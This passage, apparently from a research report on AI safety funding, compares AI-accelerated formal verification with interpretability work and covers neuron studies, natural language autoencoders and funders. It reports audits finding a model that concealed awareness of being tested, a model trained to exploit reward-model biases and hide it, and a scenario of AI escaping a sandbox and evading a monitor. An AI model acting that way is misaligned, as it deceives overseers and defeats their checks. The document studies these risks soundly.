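Verifying a new operating-system core for confining AI, about the size of seL4, would take 20 person-years of proof work without AI, about five at Sergey's rate, and three weeks at Theorem Labs' rate. Sergey's figure is safer for planning because it covers a whole project and because the new core would have no earlier version from which to generate a specification. With the models of late 2026, the proofs alone could well take much less than five person-years, and deciding what the core must guarantee might then take longer than proving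 that it does.

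## Case reports from interpretability work at AI companies

The most discussed interpretability results of 2026 depend on judgements about what neurons and activations mean. This makes it harder to tell how much of the progress came from AI than in a large proof project, which ends with a theorem that outsiders can recheck in a day. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that most neurons in modern language models have one main meaning. Anthropic trained models to translate activations into text and then used the translations to audit Claude.

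### The claim that neurons are already clean

When Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, only 1.7% were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others were wrong to read the evidence as showing that neurons are a mess.

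The best-known evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as a sign of superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. If that is right, researchers can learn little from a single neuron and first have to separate the concepts with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

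Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Head Topics adds that Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

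Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures in language models to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might conclude that the network had combined them arbitrarily.

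Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, working with AI tools, judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons to have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, Goodfire's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

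### Why the figures are not comparable

Zvi Mowshowitz calls the essay a solid contribution but points out that the share of interpretable neurons did not jump from 1.7% to 90%, since the two figures come from different models and use different units and standards.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata's recount, 2026 | Goodfire's audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
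| Unit | Neurons | Neurons (random sample of 500) | Neuron poles |
| Standard | A label lets GPT-4 predict the activations | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

The two GPT-2 XL figures are the closest comparison because they come from the same network. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the 95% margin of error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points. But a neuron can have one clear meaning and still have a label that predicts its activations badly. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks a feeling of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. The idea is easy to understand, but a reader would struggle to predict how strongly the neuron will activate on each word of a product review.

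Counting poles separately also raises the figure. Suppose a neuron's positive pole responds to legal language and its negative pole to recipes. The neuron has two unrelated meanings, but its poles count as two successes. If 90% of poles have one main meaning and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles meet that standard in 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still have two different meanings.

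Cammarata acknowledges that the score depends on where the auditor sets the thresholds. Including weaker activations brings in more loosely related material, such as other voyages and steam engines for a *Titanic* neuron. In small samples of only strong activations, he found that about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. He included a single score mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and he advises against relying on its exact value.

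### Objections from other researchers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that, to Nanda, several of Cammarata's examples still look like neurons with more than one meaning, and that he doesn't think the essay changes the big picture much.

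Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that understanding part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. This objection would apply even if every label were right. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when it activates with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs. Most pairs surely do nothing interesting together, but a list of neuron meanings doesn't identify the ones that do.

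Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This is compatible with Goodfire's 90% figure, just as someone could know nearly every word in a foreign language and still be unable to follow an argument in it.

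Cammarata expects a neural network to become easier to understand as more of its neurons are explained, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He calls the most optimistic version of this view highly speculative.

### AI labour, a looser standard or a new idea

Cammarata came up with the idea about the V shape himself. He had seen the images of cats and cars hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common. The sample of 500 neurons didn't require AI labour either. At half an hour per neuron, one person could have audited it in about six weeks in 2023. The rise from 1.7% to 70% is therefore probably due more to the change in what he was looking for than to the speed of the work.

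Better networks also explain some of the results. Cammarata trained a version of InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. In its last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. A similar effect may account for part of the difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B.

AI labour was more important in the companion paper, which tests the looser standard. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), research agents experimented on neurons of another Qwen model and wrote a description of each. A second model then used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate the neurons, and was right 95% of the time. The test was easy because the passages that did not activate the neurons were random text. A label that is far too broad can still pass such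 a test, as EleutherAI's example of the word "stop" showed.

In a second, harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damages the model's output, and then replaced its strong activations with ones an AI had guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Text written using the agents' descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are much better evidence than a judgement that a neuron seems to be about one thing.

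Tigges and colleagues also give a reason for ignoring weak activations. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in one type of layer, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The human experts in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study lost points by trying to describe weak activations, so they may have spent some of that effort on details that hardly affect the model. But a small average increase in error can hide a large increase on a few rare inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

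*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, provides independent support by examining what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. It describes a neuron in Llama that activates for a password-cracking tool and for a question about the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, even though the inputs look unrelated. The paper reports that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

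This suggests that the "looser" standard is partly an improvement. One way to measure how much each cause contributed would be to score new descriptions of the same 500 GPT-2 XL neurons by the 2023 method. If the scores stayed low, the new definition would explain most of the gain, while high scores would show that people and AI had become better at writing descriptions.

A standard this flexible also needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to social emotions, because the statistics had not corrected for the number of places they looked. Many interpretability methods, besides the feature labels that Heap and colleagues tested, also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.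 A 90% success rate means much more if the same auditors, using the same standard, find few clear meanings in an untrained network.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a whole activation into a few short paragraphs of text, rather than labelling neurons or features one by one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to train an NLA from copies of the model being studied.

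1. They run text through the original model, which stays unchanged, and record its activation h at one token, usually in a middle or late layer.
2. A copy called the verbalizer receives h in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
4. A program measures the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that led to smaller errors.

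The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the share of variation it explains:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of ĥ) / (average squared error of guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score needs no human judgement, so training can continue for as long as someone pays for the computation. But the score doesn't directly reward explanations for being true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle invent a private code. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising.

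The researchers prevent this by first training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from ordinary writing. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. None of these changes lowered the score much, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. A drawback of the starting summaries is that the verbalizer begins by imitating one model's guesses about how models think.

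### What the translations revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

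The same pattern appeared in transcripts that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The finding is convincing because the confirming evidence came from the training data rather than the NLA.

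In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

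The most important finding for safety was that the model often seemed to recognise a test without writing that it had. In one scenario, it learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and it chose not to blackmail the engineer. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

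In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanations showed signs of test awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

These percentages depend on the procedure. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any token's explanation mentioned a test. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the procedure would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts as test-aware. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such mistakes are rarer, at least on ordinary text. The procedure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected such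 suspicion, probably because the 50 tokens seldom fell near the relevant sentence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates only to compare situations. The comparisons came out as expected. Rewriting test questions to look more like real requests tended to lower the measured awareness. The measured awareness also rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened that representation.

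The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects behaviour. They asked the model for an odd number, but the background instructions said even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They then edited the NLA's explanation to say that even numbers earned a penalty, turned the edited text back into an activation, and used its difference from the original to steer the model. The model gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it in a random direction. This is good evidence that the explanation described something the model was using, though the behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't easily reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

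### A test with a hidden motive

To test whether NLAs help with an entire investigation, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to misbehave. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes and avoided telling people to see a doctor.

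An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had its odd habits because it knew about the biases and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

A sparse autoencoder had features for parts of the behavior, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of biases in reward models, so it did not reveal the motive. The NLA's explanations sometimes stated the motive explicitly, although its training text contained nothing about the Oxford study. The verbalizer had probably inherited the knowledge from the misbehaving model, since it started as a copy of that model.

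An AI investigation is easy to repeat, which makes a 12% success rate more useful than it may sound. If the runs are independent, ten of them have a 72% chance of finding the motive at least once, compared with 26% at a 3% success rate. Someone then has to recognise the right report among nine or so wrong ones. The grader in this experiment knew the answer, but in a real audit people would have to test the competing explanations, which is the slow part of the work.

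The NLA added nothing when the agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study; a plain search worked well there. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer referred to individual biases but not the motive behind them. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agents found.

### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements. In a test with a rhyme about a rabbit, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another named a specific chronicle when the passage was about Korean historical records in general. These errors tend to be related to the subject, and statements about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations. Statements that recur in explanations of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true.

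More training improved the reconstruction, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat. Deleting a true statement from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The reconstruction score is therefore a weak check on any single sentence, even though it works well enough to train the whole system.

People can catch false statements about the text by reading it, but this doesn't work for statements about what the model was thinking, which are the ones an auditor cares about. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible thought that the activation doesn't contain. A sparse autoencoder or a probe has less scope for this because it performs only simple arithmetic on the activation.

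Anthropic's researchers therefore use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which they then check by other means, as they did with the training data and the calculator. Reading a few paragraphs from an NLA can replace hours of examining features, but it shortens the checking only if the suggestions are good enough that people pursue far fewer wrong ones. Neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary gives a figure for the time saved.

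Compute also limits the method. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Running it on every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of explanation, so auditors have to choose which parts to read. An NLA also can't replace a circuit explanation, because it describes what an activation contains at one point but doesn't show how the network computed it.

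### Why two leading teams changed course

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its "pragmatic" turn in December 2025. The team was disappointed with progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks, so it decided to choose problems that matter for safety, try simple methods first and measure success on concrete tasks. Other researchers had similar experiences. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results. When researchers used these maps for practical jobs such as lie detection, simpler methods generally worked as well or better.

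Anthropic's team changed its priorities a year later. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. In May, Anthropic still called NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, so progress since then has been quick.

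The timing only partly supports the conclusion that AI speeds up useful readouts, such as monitors and translated activations, more than complete accounts of circuits. Google DeepMind's team changed course before most of the 2026 studies of interpretability agents appeared, mainly because the ambitious methods had performed poorly. Anthropic also wants results within 18 months because its models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A team with that deadline would favour readouts even if AI sped up both kinds of work equally.

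The method behind NLAs is stronger evidence. Their training depends on an automatic score, which circuit explanations still lack, so developers can use large amounts of computation to improve a readout without having a person judge each attempt.

Goodfire, by contrast, uses agents to pursue the complete account that the two larger teams have put aside. If most neurons are clear enough for an agent to describe, the number of neurons matters less, and AI labour could make a full map affordable. But a full map wouldn't guarantee a better monitor. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they needed no such examples and also helped auditors find hidden behaviour.

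On balance, AI has so far helped more with readouts than with circuit explanations. There is no good automatic check on circuit explanations, so this could plausibly continue for the next year or two. The two teams' decisions add little evidence for this because both teams faced the same disappointments and similar deadlines. A method that tested neuron descriptions in combination, as Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks requires, could quickly make AI more useful for circuit explanations, since agents already write the individual descriptions at scale.

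## What the difference implies for funding

AI has made proofs much cheaper to produce than circuit explanations, but funders could draw opposite conclusions. One might fund proofs because the same grant now buys many more of them, while another might fund circuit research because AI won't do it without help any time soon. The right choice depends on what others already fund and on whether one kind of result can replace the other.

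### Who pays now

ARIA's programme to develop AI with mathematical safety guarantees has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million that the agency moved from machine learning to proof tools was originally meant for a single non-profit. ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed, after paying up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme at the time, told ARIA that they would probably have chosen no team, because they now expected many of the capabilities to arrive "soon by default".

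ARIA had committed its whole tooling budget by May 2026, according to Ammann, the current programme director (*Safeguarded AI*). New applicants can still get money to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The programme ends in late 2027.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project covers more fields. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists interpretability and benchmark design among its priority areas. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and ARIA also contribute. More than 800 applicants competed for 60 grants, which averaged about £450,000. The institute promised a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme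 that year as unlikely.

In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA pays mainly for the formal side. In March 2026 it chose 13 university-based teams for expMath, a programme to develop AI that can work with mathematicians. One team will receive $5 million over three years (UCLA Samueli, *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math*, 2026). DARPA also launched a programme to combine machine learning with components whose properties people can prove (Daigle, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, 2026). In 2025 it announced seed money for defence companies to try existing verification tools (Daigle, *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*, 2025).

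Philanthropists give more than any of these programmes, and their giving is growing quickly. The table shows six of the largest funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to each other.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
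| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF, funded by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

The total rises from $535 million to $1.75 billion, but only part of it pays for technical research. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The bulletin doesn't divide the newer totals between research fields, so nobody can use them to compare funding for proof and interpretability.

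Investors appear to favor formal proof. Harmonic, which makes the prover Aristotle, raised $75 million in September 2024, $100 million in July 2025 and $120 million in November 2025, according to SVDaily's *Harmonic Raises $120 Million Series C* (2025). Axiom, which makes Axiom Prover, raised $200 million in March 2026 with only about 20 employees, according to The Indian Express's *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). &Truth, a newer company, has raised $70 million to verify software, according to Inc. Russia.

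Two smaller companies bring the total to about $603 million. Pramaana Labs, which turns tax codes and clinical protocols into formal rules, raised $27 million, according to Business Standard's *Pramaana Labs raises $27 million in seed funding led by Khosla Ventures*. Lanyon AI (2026) raised $10.6 million for software that generates code and proofs together.

Goodfire raised $200 million over two rounds, a third as much as these five companies. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic (Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*) and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

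AI companies pay for both fields from their own budgets, so their spending is harder to compare. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ large interpretability teams. Anthropic and OpenAI are also trying to verify ordinary software, as Metz reported for The New York Times in November 2026. Companies would spend much of this money even if they had no concern for AI safety, because customers want software with fewer bugs. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Aristotle can now check programs in C and chip designs in Verilog, both of which have large commercial markets. A charity that pays for a general-purpose prover is therefore competing with companies that expect to sell one.

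### When AI might automate interpretability

A forecast from 2025 gives a 66% chance that AI will automate open-ended interpretability research, including the invention of new methods, at some point between 2027 and 2030. It relies on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes about half the time. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the waiting time is:

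time = doubling time × log₂(horizon needed / horizon now)

The forecast assumes that open-ended interpretability needs a horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours and that horizons double every 100 to 250 days. If, for illustration, the best models had a horizon of two hours in mid-2025, it would have to double 4.3 times to reach 40 hours and 9.0 times to reach 1,000 hours.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every 250 days |
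|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | September 2026 | mid-2028 |
| 1,000 hours | December 2027 | August 2031 |

These four dates roughly surround the forecast's interval. Both assumptions contribute to their spread, but the required horizon is harder to estimate. Researchers can measure how long a paper took, but if several people could have worked on parts of it at once, the required horizon may be only the length of the longest part that one person had to do from start to finish.

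Recent results suggest the early dates are realistic, at least for programming. Ammann cites an Epoch AI test, published in April 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. The estimate for a human engineer was 2 to 17 weeks. Even 2 weeks is 80 hours at 40 hours a week, which is above the forecast's lower threshold of 40 hours, and stronger models have come out since.

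However, one success on one task doesn't establish a time horizon. The estimate of human effort, two to 17 weeks, is also very loose. That range spans about three doublings, which take between ten months and two years at the forecast's rates. An agent that rebuilds an existing program can also compare its output with the original, which is a much better check than researchers have for a circuit explanation.

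The forecast itself depends on such a check, because it assumes that developers can score interpretability methods on hidden prediction tasks. It gives a 15% chance that clever searches over prompts will beat looking inside the network on every task. It also allows that people might need more than a year to absorb what an automated method had found. Automation in 2027 could therefore produce better prediction tools quickly without giving people a better understanding of networks until 2028 or later. The failures of Claude Opus 4.8 on open-ended questions also suggest that understanding could lag behind the tools, because its agents had time left but couldn't decide what to try next.

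Formal verification seems to have no comparable forecast with a date and an interval. In its call for proposals for expMath, DARPA hypothesises that automating abstraction will speed up mathematics "by orders of magnitude", but gives no date. The nearest thing to a schedule is in DARPA's Intrinsic Market Resilience programme, which looks for weaknesses in the rules of financial and energy markets. Its teams must settle 70% of their conjectures by proof or counterexample in the first phase, 80% in the second and 95% in the third, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA IMR program targets weaknesses in market designs*. The programme runs for 32 months between fiscal years 2027 and 2029.

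These figures are targets that DARPA sets to push its teams, not forecasts. They also cover only the stage after someone has built a formal model. In the pilot study, researchers modelled by hand about a tenth of Nasdaq's order processing. An automated reasoning program then disproved their conjecture that the order book holds only orders that can be executed. The researchers changed the model to forbid an unusual type of order and proved the conjecture for the repaired version.

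A forecast for proof writing alone would come too late to be useful, since AI systems already solve whole benchmarks. The horizon formula also fits proof poorly, because agents can divide a theorem into lemmas and rely on the kernel to check each one, so no single agent has to work reliably for 1,000 hours. It is uncertain when AI will be able to write good specifications and models of real systems, and that date may be closer to when it can do open-ended interpretability research.

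### Three rules for dividing a budget

A funder who expects AI to speed up proof more than interpretability could follow any of three rules. The first is to fund the work that AI will speed up most, because each pound will produce more. The second is to fund the work that AI will speed up least, because nobody else will get it done cheaply. The third is to fund complements, the inputs that become more valuable as AI's output gets cheaper.

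The last two rules overlap but are not the same. Tracing every circuit by hand in a model that nobody uses any more is slow work that AI may leave undone, but cheap AI labour doesn't make the result more valuable. A reliable test for circuit explanations, however, becomes more useful with every explanation that an AI proposes.

A small example shows why none of these rules is right in general. Suppose a funder has a budget of 10, and one unit of money buys one unit of either kind of research without AI. AI then makes proof 20 times faster and interpretability 3 times faster. These speed-ups are illustrative, like the ones in the earlier project examples. If the funder spends x on proof and the rest on interpretability, the outputs are:

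P = 20x and I = 3(10 − x)

The best choice of x depends on how much safety the two outputs produce together.

| How the outputs combine | Value to maximise | Best spending on proof | Best spending on interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up, and units are worth the same | P + I | 10 | 0 |
| They add up, but a unit of proof is worth a tenth as much | P/10 + I | 0 | 10 |
| The funder needs equal amounts of both | the smaller of P and I | 1.3 | 8.7 |
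| Each makes the other more valuable | √(P × I) | 5 | 5 |

If the two outputs can be added together, spending everything on proof produces 200 units, compared with 30 for interpretability. But if a unit of proof is worth only a tenth of a unit of interpretability, those 200 units are worth 20, and interpretability is the better choice. Proof is the better choice only if a unit of it is worth more than 0.15 units of interpretability.

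If the funder needs equal amounts of both, then 20x = 3(10 − x), which gives x = 1.3. About 87% of the money goes to interpretability because AI has made the matching amount of proof so cheap. In the last row, the split is even regardless of the speed-ups.

A funder can learn more by asking what the results will be used for than by measuring the speed-ups more precisely. If slow specification work cut the speed-up for proof from 20-fold to 5-fold, the first two answers would stay the same and the third would fall from 87% to about 63%.

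The third case is the most realistic for proofs about trained networks, because the known ways of covering all of a network's inputs depend on understanding the network. More work on proofs without better descriptions of the networks would produce more guarantees that are too weak to use.

Formal proof can be worth funding for the software around an AI system. Suppose harm occurs only if an AI both escapes a sandbox and evades a monitor, with independent chances of 10% and 20%. The combined risk is 2%, and halving either chance halves it. The funder should then buy whichever improvement is cheaper, which is probably the sandbox if AI can write most of the proofs. But if 4 of the 10 percentage points come from hardware faults and mistakes in the specification, perfect proofs would still leave a combined risk of 0.8%. A verified sandbox would also do almost nothing to stop an AI from misleading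 its users through the answers it is allowed to give.

A funder also has to account for what others spend. Suppose again that the funder needs equal amounts of both outputs, and that others already spend 2 on proof and nothing on interpretability. Their spending produces 40 units of proof. The funder's whole budget can buy only 30 units of interpretability, so the funder should spend all 10 on interpretability. The $603 million in verification companies makes something like this plausible. That figure is only a rough guide, because much of the companies' work will cover commercial software, and a company may not share its best prover.

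### Whether to buy the work now

A funder who decides that a piece of work is worth having can still wait for it to become cheaper. Let C be the cost today and suppose the work will be s times cheaper after t years. Let b be the value of having the result one year earlier, and L the value of whatever people learn by doing the work now. Buying now is better if:

b × t + L > C × (1 − 1/s)

Suppose a proof costs $1 million today and will be 20 times cheaper in two years. Waiting saves $950,000. Unless people would learn something from doing the proof now, having the result early must be worth at least $475,000 a year to justify paying for it today. For work that costs the same today but becomes only 3 times cheaper, the threshold is about $333,000 a year. Paying now for labour that AI will soon replace therefore needs a stronger justification than paying for labour that will stay expensive.

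The price can fall by a factor of much more than 20. A team that included Chuyue Sun, who has since joined &Truth, built an AI tool that verified the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for less than $500, according to Inc. Russia. A similar task had earlier taken three specialists five months. At $150 an hour, their time would cost about $360,000.

ARIA's cancelled competition is a real example of this argument. The agency would have paid for several years of machine-learning work that it expected AI companies to do anyway, and it would have learned little that it needed for the rest of the programme. Within a year, general-purpose models could solve every problem on PutnamBench, so cancelling the competition looks right in hindsight, though it could have gone wrong. If there is a one-in-four chance that the cheap labour won't arrive within two years, the expected saving in the $1 million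 example falls from $950,000 to about $713,000, and a funder who has waited may end up with neither the result nor a team that could produce it.

ARIA's current call for cybersecurity projects shows when funding work early makes sense. AI has made it easy to find weaknesses in existing software. With help from Claude Mythos and other models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month of 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined, according to Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. Attackers can search for such bugs too, so a verified component that arrives two years late may be worth far less. ARIA's teams work in eight-week cycles, which lets the agency stop paying people for any step that AI takes over.

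Early interpretability work can be worth funding for what researchers learn from it. The first researchers to trace circuits by hand found out where the method fails, and their circuits became test cases for agents. Paying people to label another 100,000 features by hand would teach researchers very little, and automated labels already cost a fraction of a cent each.

Training people, by contrast, doesn't get faster if funders wait. A four-year doctorate that starts in 2027 will end in 2031, after the forecast's 66% interval has ended. A student who learns mainly to run standard interventions may find that agents do that job better. Learning to design experiments that could disprove an explanation, or to work out what a system must guarantee, is a safer investment, though it still depends on AI staying weak at these tasks for several more years.

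### Better targets for automated experiments

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a related argument for paying people to decide what AI should measure. Cotton-Barratt defines empirical alignment research as designing and running experiments once someone has chosen an aim, and conceptual research as working out what the aim should be, how to reach it and how to measure progress. Direct alignment work is making a particular AI system safer, for example by auditing its training data. Researchers usually design benchmarks alongside their experiments, but Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work because it is harder to automate.

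An AI that can run alignment experiments needs nearly the same skills as one that can run experiments to make models more capable. Companies are already racing to build the second kind, so extra money to automate empirical alignment research would change little. Specifying better metrics for those automated researchers to optimize would be more useful.

Chen and colleagues' study of ten measurable failures supports this, because their top-ranked method against deception did no better in open conversations than a mid-ranked one. More agents would probably have raised the benchmark scores further without making the model more honest. The same $4-an-hour labour could have been more valuable with a benchmark that better predicted behaviour in conversation.

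The argument is weaker where interpretability needs tools that aren't needed to build a better chatbot, such as transcoders trained on the altered models in *Pando*. A general research agent could help train these, but someone has to decide to train them and pay for the computing. Researchers outside the companies may also have to wait for the best agents, since Alpöge used an internal version of Claude for the Riemann hypothesis. Grants for computing, access and interpretability software can therefore speed up empirical work, even if grants for general research agents can't.

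Cotton-Barratt would also like to automate conceptual research, with better training data, software that gets more out of existing models, and benchmarks for conceptual skill. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that this could help produce dangerous technologies as well as safety research, but thinks it is probably still worthwhile. Building the benchmarks would also be difficult, because people first have to agree on which conceptual research is good, and their disagreements may last for years, as Carlsmith pointed out about philosophy. Funders could start with narrower skills that experts agree on, such as finding the gap in a specification or the flaw in an experiment.

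Direct alignment work is the hardest of the three for outside funders to support. For example, Anthropic discovered that some training examples paired English questions with foreign-language answers, but this required access to the training data. An independent group could develop the method and test it on open models, then rely on companies to use it.

The same reasoning applies to formal verification. The companies and their investors have strong reasons to automate proof writing, where the target is exact. They have much less reason to decide what a system that confines an AI must guarantee, and a prover can't start until someone has decided it.

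### What counts as a complement

Specifications are the clearest complement to automatic proof. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust comes to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to examine these carefully. ARIA pays for software to help them find unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Its cybersecurity call also requires an explicit description of what an attacker can do, and a separate team will try to break into each verified system.

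Those attacks are worth funding because a proof covers only what people thought to model. Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson's company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. In the same article, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of the verification company Proofcraft warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security. Lanyon AI tries to prevent mismatches between code and proof by generating both from a single specification. This removes one source of error but makes a mistake in the specification more serious, because the code and the proof will both repeat it.

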